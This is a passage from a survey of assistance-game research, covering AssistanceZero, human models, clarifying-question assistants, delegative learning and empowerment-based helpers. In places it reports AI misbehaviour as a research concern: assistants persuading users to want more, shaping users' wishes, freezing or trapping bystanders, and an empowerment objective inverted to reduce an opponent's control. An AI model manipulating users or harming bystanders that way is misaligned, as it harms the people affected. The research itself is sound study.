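Laidlaw and colleagues thought PPO was struggling to learn two things at once from a noisy signal: what the human wants and what to do about it. Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates the two. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search, which simulates many possible continuations before each move. AlphaZero can do this because it knows the rules. An assistant doesn't know what the human will do next or which blocks will earn points, so AssistanceZero learns to predict both. Its network takes in everything that has happened so far and produces four outputs:

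- how promising each of the assistant's actions looks,
- how much reward to expect from this point on,
- the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house,
- the probability of each action the human might take next.

The block predictions serve as the robot's belief about θ. The network gives ten probabilities for each of 1,100 locations, or 11,000 numbers, instead of listing 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. These probabilities leave out the links between locations. If a wall is equally likely to be all wood or all stone, each block gets a 50 percent chance of being either, and the output doesn't show that the blocks must match. The probabilities are still enough to score a single action, because each block is scored separately. The links matter when the human places one stone block, and the network can then revise its predictions for the whole wall.

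Each round of the search works as follows:

1. Starting from the current history h, choose the assistant action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c × π(a | h) × √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Here Q is the average result of a in earlier rounds, π is the network's view of how promising it is, N(h, a) is how often the search has tried it, N(h) is the total for all actions, and c sets how much to explore.
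2. Draw a human action at random from the network's predictions.
3. Work out the next state and estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted houses. A block with a 70 percent chance of being right is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
4. Add both actions to the history, run the network again and continue until the search reaches a history it hasn't seen before. There, use the network's estimate of future reward.
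5. Pass the result back to update the averages along the path.

The network makes new predictions after each imagined human action, so the search accounts for what the assistant would learn from the human. It scores each block she places using the predictions made after she places it, because someone who knows θ and places a stone block has probably put it where it belongs.

The assistant trains with a simulated human on houses known to the training program, which can therefore check the assistant's predictions against them. Training took about eight million steps of play. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistant with a human model that imitates real players, on houses the assistant had never seen. The assistant built 27 percent of the house. The human model placed or broke 158 blocks instead of the 200 it needed alone, and the completed share of the house rose from 71 to 80 percent.

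Switching the search off during play made no difference, so its benefit came from training the network. But removing the network's memory layers reduced the assistant's contribution to slightly below zero, because the assistant could no longer accumulate evidence about θ.

### Eight models of the human

Training the assistant requires a rule π_H for how the human acts, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two were reinforcement learning programs trained to build houses alone, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three were networks trained by behaviour cloning to predict a person's next action. The last three used piKL, which runs a tree search for high reward but favours actions to which a behaviour cloning network gives high probability.

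The data came from five people who built houses in 18 sessions. They worked alone in half of the sessions, and in the other half an experienced player helped them without seeing the goal. Each kind of imitation model had three versions, one trained on the solo sessions, one on the assisted sessions and one on both.

The table shows each model's error in predicting real actions (lower is better) and how much of a house it had built alone after 10 and 20 minutes.

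| Human model | Error, people alone | Error, people with an assistant | Built after 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, solo data | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% | 58% |
| Imitation, assisted data | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% | 71% |
| Imitation, both | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo data | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% | 82% |
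| piKL, assisted data | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, both | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 80% | 95% |

The errors are logarithmic. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the best imitation model typically gave a person's actual next action a probability of about 15 percent, while the PPO model gave it about one in 200,000. The PPO model was trained to approximate a Boltzmann-rational human, the standard assumption in this field. It built houses much faster than people do but predicted their actions very poorly.

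The imitation models predicted well but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated over a long session. Adding search corrected this but slightly reduced accuracy. Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the balance between imitation and search by hand. piKL built faster than real people when they gave more weight to reward, and slower when they gave more weight to imitation.

The researchers also trained an assistant with each of the eight human models and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with piKL models generally did best, and those trained with PPO or AlphaZero models did worst. This test is useful because a designer never has an exact model of the human that the robot will meet, but it covers only the kinds of human that the researchers thought to model.

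Accurate prediction doesn't normally show that a model has separated what people want from how they pursue it, because the two can't be distinguished from behaviour alone. The researchers avoided this problem by telling the builders which house to build. Because the researchers knew θ in every session, they had to learn only how people act on it.

Even when an assistant is present, piKL plans as if the assistant will do nothing. It therefore plans as a literal human would, although its imitation component may have learned some teaching behavior from the assisted sessions. Laidlaw and colleagues report that their assistant understands "pragmatic communication", but much of its skill may come from interpreting ordinary building well.

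### Tests in simulation and with people

For the main comparison, the human model was piKL trained on both kinds of session. Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by methods similar to those used for current AI products. The pretrained assistant learned to predict the next action from 10,000 simulated building sessions with the goal removed, much as a code-completion tool learns from existing code. The fine-tuned assistant started from that network and learned to imitate the experienced player who helped in the assisted sessions.

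| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the human model about 27 percent of its actions, while the other two saved about 2 percent. The comparison favours AssistanceZero because it had trained with the same human model used in the test, and the fine-tuned assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to imitate. Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the fine-tuned assistant thoroughly, trying 540 combinations of settings, but more data might have helped it more than better settings. They didn't test full RLHF, partly because a single action, such as a step to the left, is hard to judge in isolation.

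The study with people is better evidence. Each of 16 participants built the same house five times. They first practiced alone, then built it once alone, once with the fine-tuned assistant, once with AssistanceZero, and once with an expert human who couldn't see the goal. The researchers balanced the order of these four rounds across participants because people get faster with practice, and they didn't tell participants which assistant was which.

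With AssistanceZero, participants needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone (p < 0.05 on a one-sided test). They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Several were impressed by how it handled corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the participant broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would remove the others. The human model lets the assistant learn from these corrections even when the participant isn't trying to teach it, because someone who only wants to finish the house still gains a point by breaking a wrong block.

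The game showed participants the house they had to build as a translucent blueprint over the landscape, and they had already built it at least once before they met an assistant. Like the human in CIRL, they knew θ from the start. The study therefore shows that a learned human model can replace the computed policy for at least one task with real people, but it doesn't test what happens when people don't know what they want. The people who originally designed the houses may well have made decisions as they went along, but AssistanceZero treats each finished house as a goal that existed before building began.

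### Training both players together, or letting the robot go first

Instead of fixing a model of the human in advance, a designer can train a simulated human along with the robot, as Woodward, Finn and Hausman did in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2020). The simulated human knows the task, the robot doesn't, and both learn by reinforcement. Each can adapt to the other, so the simulated human can learn to teach, which a fixed model can't do. But the pair may also settle on a private code, as with the red and blue buttons, that a real person wouldn't understand. Laidlaw and colleagues caution that human models based on reinforcement learning can differ a lot from real behaviour. In their tests, such models produced the worst assistants, although they had trained those models alone.

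The robot can also announce its policy and let the human respond. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a human who walks through a maze to a target while a robot that doesn't know the target unlocks doors. At the start of each episode, the robot commits to a policy, which amounts to choosing the layout of the maze. The human sees the policy and picks her best route. She doesn't need to consider what the robot believes, because her actions can't change its policy during the episode. Choosing her route is therefore an ordinary single-agent problem, and so is predicting the route she would choose under any given reward function.

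The robot learns between episodes, and it can choose mazes that reveal more about what the human values. Suppose she can collect one of two prizes, A or B, and each step of delay multiplies a prize's value by 0.9. If the prizes are equally far away and she takes B, the robot learns only that she values B more. Repeating that maze won't show how much more. If the robot makes the route to B five steps longer and she still takes B, then B is worth at least 1/0.9⁵, or 1.69, times as much to her as A. If she switches to A when the route is ten steps longer, B is worth at most 2.87 times as much.

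Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that some mazes or other environments are ideal for learning rewards, and give a method whose average regret approaches zero over time under mild conditions when the human responds optimally. Their experiments, on random decision problems and specially built mazes, produced much better reward estimates than ordinary IRL. The paper also covers Boltzmann-rational humans. But the human must know her reward function and be able to understand the robot's whole policy before she starts. That seems realistic for a maze but not for an assistant with its own neural network.

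### Assistants that ask questions

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying their method to language models. Messages would be actions, θ would be a written description of a task, one language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. They expect this setup to reward clarifying questions. It could also reduce the incentive to deceive, because the judge would see the task description and could mark down an answer that only fooled the user.

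*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) describes a similar system, REVOIR, which doesn't train the assistant. It also fixes a user policy and solves for what the assistant should do, but only approximately and only one step ahead. A language model proposes a few things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's replies to possible questions and asks one only if the expected improvement is large enough to justify asking.

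Suppose a user asks for lunch and is equally likely to want soup or a sandwich. The right meal is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and a question and its answer together subtract 0.1. Guessing is worth 0.5 on average and asking is worth 0.9, so the assistant should ask. If she can exchange a wrong meal for the right one, losing only 0.1, guessing is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, so the assistant should guess. If a wrong meal also wastes ingredients worth 0.3, guessing is worth only 0.8, so the assistant should ask.

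In a simulated kitchen where users have hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences when it had examples of other users. An assistant fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. When simulated users could correct an answer to an ambiguous question, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer clarifications in total.

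Nguyen-Hien and colleagues deliberately gave REVOIR a different model of the user from the one that played the user in the tests. This is a mild test of the assumption that the robot knows how the human acts, since both models were language models following prompts. They leave tests with real users to future work. They keep the assumption that the human knows the reward function, because the simulated user receives the true θ and answers from it. If the person ordering lunch doesn't know which meal she would enjoy, her answer is a guess. Asking is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, less than serving a meal at random, but an assistant that assumes she knows will still value asking at 0.9.

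*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) relaxes a different part of the model by replacing the single fixed θ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change. Ma, Qu and colleagues call this an open-universe assistance game. For example, someone shopping for a cake may start with "buy cake ingredients", then decide on vanilla for 12 people, then rule out dairy. Their system, GOOD, uses language models to propose sets of goals after each exchange, drop unlikely ones and rank the rest by comparing them in pairs.

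Ranking candidate goals works better than proposing them. In a test on 30 multiple-choice questions, pairwise comparison always picked the right goal when it was among 20 candidates, while asking a model directly succeeded 56 to 63 percent of the time. When a language model had to generate the candidates, every method scored between 27 and 37 percent. This is the old problem of a prior that leaves out the true θ. A belief written in ordinary language can in principle include any goal, but each goal must first be proposed.

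In simulated shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that only read the conversation, though it cost somewhat more to run. The simulated users had fixed profiles, so the tests provide little evidence about people whose goals really change. Ma and colleagues define the reward as the number of current goals satisfied, and the set of goals can change during play. A robot that planned well could therefore increase its reward by persuading a shopper to want three more items that are already on the shelf. GOOD doesn't plan in this way, but the definition has the same weakness as the real-time reward in the music listener example.

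*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these language-model projects that starts with users who can't yet say what they want. Kim, Lee and colleagues don't present it as an assistance game, but their simulated user resembles the human in the assistive bandit. This user has a hidden tree of wishes that runs from vague to specific, such as an animal, then a pet, then a cat, and at first she knows only the vague ones. She can't answer if the assistant asks what kind of pet she wants, but if it suggests a cat or writes a draft with a cat in it, she recognises what she wants and can ask for it from then on. The assistant earns a point for each wish it helps her discover and loses up to a point for long-windedness.

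Assistants that mainly asked clarifying questions did badly with these users. When Kim and colleagues instructed one language model to help users discover their wishes, it asked questions the users couldn't answer, and its discovery score on a drawing task fell from 45.6 to 40.0. Instructions helped another model, which offered concrete options. Training it on the simulated users raised its creative writing score from 39.0 with instructions alone to 45.2.

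They also ran a study in which 75 people wrote a story, poem or essay with one of three assistants. Unlike the Minecraft players, participants picked a topic and had no finished goal to copy. With the trained assistant, 84 percent rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80 percent for the original model and 72 percent for the instructed one. If the groups were equal in size, those percentages are 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so the trained assistant led the original model by one person. Participants did reach high satisfaction earlier with the trained assistant, and some said it anticipated what they were thinking.

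The simulated user's tree never changes, so an assistant can only uncover wishes that are already there. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may form their wishes entirely through the conversation, which would give the assistant more influence over them. In a short writing task, people genuinely reversed a preference in only four of the 75 conversations. But someone who accepts the suggestion of a cat behaves the same way whether she has recognised an existing wish or just acquired a new one.

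## Delegation and empowerment as ways to help without solving for the human's policy

The Minecraft and language-model assistants plan using a prediction of what the user will do next. A robot can also help without one. In delegation, an approach developed by the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, the robot lets a person decide whenever its own mistake might be permanent. Another approach, based on a measure of control called empowerment, is to give the person more control over what happens and let her choose the goal.

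### Handing decisions to an advisor

In Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a robot acts in an environment it doesn't know, for a reward it doesn't know and never sees. An advisor knows both. Each round has three steps:

1. The robot either takes an action itself or delegates.
2. If it delegates, the advisor picks an action, which has the same effect as if the robot had taken it.
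3. The robot sees the advisor's action and what happens next, but not the reward.

Kosoy describes this as a special case of CIRL. It is designed for environments with traps, which are states that ruin all future reward once the robot enters them. The robots in the assistive bandit could explore freely because no single trial did lasting damage. A robot that explores freely in an environment with traps will eventually fall into one.

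The advisor can make mistakes, but costly ones must be rare. Let Q(h, a) be the value of taking action a after history h and playing perfectly from then on, and let V(h) be the value of the best action. The advisor is β-rational if, for every action,

P(a | h) ≤ exp(−β × (V(h) − Q(h, a))) × P(a* | h),

where a* is her most likely action. It follows that a* must be optimal, because otherwise its probability would have to be smaller than itself. A Boltzmann-rational advisor with rationality constant β meets this condition.

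Values lie between 0 and 1 and average the reward over a planning horizon of about t rounds. Wasting one round therefore lowers the value by only about 1/t, while a trap can lose all of it. An advisor can waste many rounds and still be almost certain to avoid traps.

One of Kosoy's examples has three actions, pictured here as buttons. The first gives a reward of 1, the second gives 0, and the third is a trap that leaves the reward at 0 forever. The robot doesn't know which button is which. Suppose t and β are both 1,000 and the advisor is Boltzmann-rational. She presses the first button 73 percent of the time and the second 27 percent of the time. Her chance of pressing the trap is less than e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A robot that always delegated to her would collect only 73 percent of the possible reward, and one that ignored her would have a one-in-three chance of hitting the trap on its first press.

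Kosoy's robot acts alone only if some action has an expected loss below 1/(β × t^(1/3)), which is 0.0001 here. Wasting a round loses 0.001, so the robot will press a button once it is more than 90 percent sure that it pays and the only alternative is that it wastes a round. If the alternative is that the button is the trap, the robot has to be more than 99.99 percent sure. At first it can't be that sure about any button, so it delegates. Once the advisor has pressed one button three times more than the other, the robot is 95 percent sure that this button pays, and it takes over. On average this takes about six delegations. (Kosoy's method also discards hypotheses that become improbable, which this calculation leaves out.)

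If the robot picks the wrong button, it will waste every later round, but it won't fall into the trap. It avoids irreversible errors by trying a risky action only after the advisor's behaviour has shown that the action is safe. A longer horizon makes the threshold stricter, which reduces the chance of settling on the wrong button.

### The guarantee and its price

Kosoy proves that the robot's expected loss, compared with perfect play, falls to zero as t grows. The robot's list of hypotheses must include the truth, and β must grow faster than t^(2/3). That exponent comes from adding up two kinds of loss:

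- The robot acts alone in roughly t rounds and loses less than 1/(β × t^(1/3)) in each, so the total is at most about t^(2/3)/β.
- It delegates in at most about t^(2/3) rounds and loses about 1/β in each, because the advisor is imperfect. This total is also about t^(2/3)/β.

Both totals go to zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3). The same calculation limits how often the robot delegates to the advisor. When the horizon is 1,000 times longer, that limit is only 100 times higher, so she has to decide in a smaller share of rounds.

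A commenter on the post asked why the robot wouldn't keep asking forever, given that any action might be catastrophic. Kosoy replied that utility is bounded, so no outcome is infinitely bad and the robot can accept a risk that shrinks as the horizon grows. Another comment pointed out that an advisor who sometimes makes mistakes will sometimes fall into the trap herself. This is true of an advisor with a fixed β who plays forever, which is why the theorem requires her to become more careful as the stakes rise. People plausibly take more care when the stakes are higher, but probably not to this extent. If a real advisor hit the trap once in every 1,000 decisions, the chance of hitting it during 100 delegations would be almost 10 percent.

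The theorem also covers an advisor who can become "corrupt", for example because someone has manipulated her or tampered with the channel that carries her decisions. It requires her to avoid corruption as strongly as if the robot would act in the worst possible way afterwards, a condition that Kosoy considers much too strong.

Delegation relaxes only CIRL's assumption that the robot can compute the human's policy. The robot no longer has to solve for an optimal policy pair or agree on a convention with the advisor. But each hypothesis on its list includes a guess about how she behaves, so it still needs a roughly correct model of her. She still has to know the reward, and in the main theorem she must also know the environment. The diner whose first try of the new lunch was bad would fail as an advisor because her most likely choice is the worse lunch, and the house buyer who can't see hidden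 flaws would fail too.

Kosoy has a partial answer for advisors who are unsure about the environment. If the robot's prior treats the advisor's beliefs as well calibrated, the robot will eventually act as well as anyone could with those beliefs. That seems a reasonable standard, since no method can guarantee success when the same action is a trap in one possible world and essential in another, and there is no way to tell in advance which world is the real one. But the result covers only uncertainty about the environment, so the advisor still has to know what she wants.

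### An advisor who is merely sane

Kosoy weakened the condition on the advisor in an October 2017 post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, and developed the result in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A "sane" advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state she takes an optimal action with at least some small probability ε. She can otherwise choose badly. In a bandit, which has no traps, even an advisor who picked arms at random would count as sane.

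In exchange, the robot now sees the reward, so the human doesn't need to know θ. The robot must still learn safely, but it no longer has to learn from her behaviour what she wants, which is the problem CIRL was meant to solve.

The 2019 paper uses an example with two possible environments to show why the robot needs help. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 every round and action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, the actions are swapped. A robot on its own can only guess, and if it guesses wrong, it is stuck with 0 reward. With a sane advisor, the robot can learn which action is safe by delegating once, because she will take the safe one.

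In general, the robot picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its belief in each one, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it hasn't yet discarded, and it delegates to the advisor if she would never take that action under at least one of them. If the true hypothesis hasn't been discarded, any action that passes this check is one the advisor might take herself. A sane advisor never takes an action that leads to a trap, so the robot's action won't lead to one either.

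When the horizon is 10,000 times longer, the limit on the share of reward lost is only ten times smaller, while the number of delegations grows about tenfold. Suppose there are two hypotheses and two actions, ε is 10 percent, and minor mistakes lose about one round's reward. With the unknown constant in the formula set to 1, the limit guarantees 90 percent of the possible reward only for horizons above about ten million rounds. The robot can do far better, as the example with one delegation shows, so the formula is of little use for predicting how often a real system would have to delegate.

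Kosoy acknowledged in the October 2017 post that even the sanity assumption was unrealistic for people. It requires that the advisor can already avoid every catastrophe, so the model can't describe an AI meant to prevent disasters that people couldn't prevent themselves. A commenter on *My Take on Vanessa Kosoy's Take on AGI Safety* objected that one of her later versions, timeline-driven delegative reinforcement learning, still relies on people to give well-calibrated estimates of their chances of success.

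*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a robot that can ask a mentor a limited number of questions. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the robot tries to maximise the product of these payoffs. Because the payoffs are multiplied, a robot that is 99.9 percent safe in each round has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, a robot must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the usual sense, the robot's regret and its rate of asking can both fall towards zero.

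This result is favourable to delegation because the robot doesn't need to observe the reward. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), which uses the same model of catastrophe, the robot's only feedback is the mentor's answers. It acts alone when the current situation is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks. The robot aims to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would, so if she can't recognise a danger, the robot won't learn to recognise it either.

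### Empowerment and a locked door

A robot that maximises empowerment makes no attempt to find out what the human wants. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment as a measure of how much control someone has over her environment. For a person in state s who can take T actions, it is

E(s) = max I(A₁, …, A_T; S_T | s).

I is the mutual information between her actions and the state S_T they lead to, measured in bits. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. If the results of her actions are certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states she can reach.

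Suppose she is in a room and can take one action.

| Doors | Where she can end up | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| One, locked | The room | 0 bits |
| One, unlocked | The room or the corridor | 1 bit |
| Two, unlocked, both to the corridor | The room or the corridor | 1 bit |
| Two, unlocked, to the corridor and the garden | The room, the corridor or the garden | 1.58 bits |
| One, unlocked, which jams half the time | The room or the corridor, unreliably | 0.32 bits |

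A robot with the key will unlock the door because doing so adds a bit, and it will do this whether or not she wants to leave. It doesn't need a model of her goals or her reasoning, and she doesn't need to know what she wants. (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac meant something different when they argued that a pragmatic robot gives people more control, since their robot does infer the goal.)

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) compared this idea with goal inference. A simulated human tried to reach a square on a grid, but heavy blocks surrounded her and only the robot could move them. When the robot knew that her goal was one of two squares, goal inference freed her every time, in an average of 2.6 steps. She succeeded in 55 percent of trials when her goal wasn't one of the two squares the robot considered, and in half when the robot considered every square.

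In the failed trials, the robot moved a block onto the human's goal. She then waited beside it, which gave the robot no more evidence about where she wanted to go, so both were stuck. The empowerment robot succeeded in every trial because it kept clearing space around her, though she took 4.8 steps on average. Du and colleagues conclude that goal inference is better when the list of goals is short and correct. They suggest combining the two methods, since a robot that also tried to increase her empowerment would have moved the block off her goal.

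In another experiment, people tried to land a simulated spacecraft with an assistant's help. Calculating empowerment was too slow, so the experiment used a rough substitute, the variance of the states that random actions lead to. The assistant learned to steady the craft, and people landed successfully more often.

### Learning to empower without a goal

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, changed the measure and found a way to calculate it in larger environments. Their "effective empowerment" is

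ℰ(π_H, π_R) = E[Σ γᵗ I(aₜᴴ; s⁺ | sₜ)],

where π_H and π_R are the policies that the human and the robot actually follow, aₜᴴ is her action at time t, and s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later. The original measure counts everything she could do, but this one counts only the influence of what she does. If she leaves the room half the time, an unlocked door gives her 1 bit. If she leaves nine times in ten, it gives her 0.47 bits.

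If she always walks out as soon as she can, her action carries no information, so the unlocked door adds nothing to the measure, even though she is the person who most wants it open. The problem is less serious if the robot serves many people with different goals, or one person whose goals change, because the actions then vary.

Myers and colleagues assume such variety when they relate empowerment to reward. They suppose that the human is Boltzmann-rational, that her reward function is drawn evenly from a space covering every state, and that she can eventually reach any state. If the robot looks far enough ahead, then

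√ℰ ≤ (β/e) × J,

where J is the average reward she earns across the possible reward functions and β is her rationality constant. High empowerment therefore guarantees some minimum average reward. It doesn't guarantee that the most empowering robot earns her the most, and a person whose wants are concentrated on a few states falls outside the theorem.

To estimate effective empowerment, Myers and colleagues train neural networks to match situations with the states that later follow from them. One prediction takes her latest action into account and another ignores it. The robot's reward is the difference between their scores:

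log P(s⁺ | s, aᴴ) − log P(s⁺ | s).

Suppose she leaves through an unlocked door half the time. Someone who saw her walk towards it would give "in the corridor" a probability of 1, and someone who hadn't would give it ½. The difference in log probability is 1 bit. If the door is locked, both would predict that she stays in the room, and the difference is zero. Reinforcement learning then trains the robot to bring about situations in which her actions make a large difference.

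With two blocks on the grid, this method eventually did about as well as the one from Du and colleagues but learned more slowly. With more blocks, it did much better, while the older method did worse than a robot that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tested their method in *Overcooked* with a simulated partner that imitated human players. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

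| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method came first in every kitchen. But the method that inferred the reward barely beat the random robot in the first kitchen and lost to it in the other two, so the results are little evidence of how empowerment would compare with a good CIRL-style assistant. In one game, the robot waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a different pot was almost full. This increased the effect of the partner's action but slowed the cooking somewhat. The study involved no real people, and the robot must be able to observe every human action.

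*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applies the idea to programming assistants. When a programmer writes routine code, the next lines are easy to predict, so her typing has little influence on the result. An assistant can empower her by writing the predictable part and stopping where she has a real choice to make.

Ellis and colleagues train the assistant on programs that people have already written. They pick a random point in a program, find the longest continuation whose total probability under a language model is above some threshold, and teach the assistant to produce exactly that continuation. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, three words with a probability of 0.9 each would pass, because 0.9³ is about 0.73. If the next word had a probability of 0.2, the total would fall to about 0.15, so the assistant would stop before that word.

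Eighteen people tried both the empowering assistant and a strong alternative, and preferred the empowering one 78 percent of the time (p = 0.015). They accepted its suggestions 31 percent more often and deleted 26 percent less of the text they had accepted. In tests with a simulated programmer, the success rate on hard problems was on average 192 percent higher with the empowering assistant than with one trained by ordinary fine-tuning.

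These results are encouraging, but the training rule measures how predictable the text is, which is only loosely related to control over the future. People may instead like short suggestions that are likely to be right. Still, the experiment shows that an assistant can be useful without guessing what a program is for, at least when the work divides neatly into routine parts and decisions.

### Options nobody wants

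Empowerment treats all states as equally worth reaching. Suppose the robot has time to unlock one door for a hungry person. One door leads to the kitchen and the other to a corridor with eight empty storerooms. Unlocking the kitchen door gives her two possible places, the kitchen and where she is now, or 1 bit of empowerment. Unlocking the corridor door gives her nine, or 3.17 bits, if she can reach any storeroom within the time considered and we don't count the corridor itself. A robot that maximises the original measure therefore unlocks the corridor door.

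Effective empowerment answers part of this objection. If she would never go into the storerooms, they add nothing, and the kitchen counts for more as long as she sometimes eats and sometimes doesn't. But a robot can learn which rooms she would use only from what she does, so her habits determine which options count. If someone has never used a library because it was always locked, the robot might see no reason to unlock it.

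Neither measure handles a person who wants to give up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. A robot that maximised empowerment would have a reason to discourage them from having the child. The same problem arises when someone takes a job, signs a lease or finishes a painting. Du and colleagues reduce the problem by adding empowerment, with an adjustable weight, to a reward for other goals. But a designer then has to know when the person wants to give up options, which is information about θ that the robot was supposed to do without.

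### Help at someone else's expense

Space and tools are often limited, so giving one person more control can leave another with less. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested how often this happens. They generated 400 small grids, each with a user and a bystander pursuing their own goals, and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's effective empowerment and others to infer and serve the user's goal, then checked whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

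The table shows the percentage of grids in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43 | 49 |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27 | 96 |

The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then, unable to pull them back, stood on the goal. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user had no reason to go there. When assistants could freeze the bystander for three steps, the one that inferred the user's goal froze him whenever he moved near the user. Yang and colleagues think it treated his movements as interference. The empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze him because its calculations already assumed that he would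 move at random.

The objection is therefore correct, but it applies at least as strongly to assistants that infer goals, including CIRL robots whose reward covers only the user. The differences between the two columns were statistically significant only in the last two rows. The definition counts any drop in empowerment, however small, so rates near one half could partly reflect chance. The baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which will sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident. An assistant that ignores the bystander therefore counts as disempowering him, even if he would have been just as stuck with no assistant.

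The obvious remedy is to include the bystander in the objective. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, and looked at 106 grids where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 percent of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer of her goals. The sum weights both people equally, which is only one possible choice, and Yang and colleagues say there is no correct answer about whom to prioritise. With several bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each can do.

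Myers and colleagues also ask whom to empower. More worryingly, they note that reversing the sign of the objective would produce a robot that minimises someone's control. This robot, too, wouldn't need to know what the person wanted. They suggest a government could use it against its political opponents.
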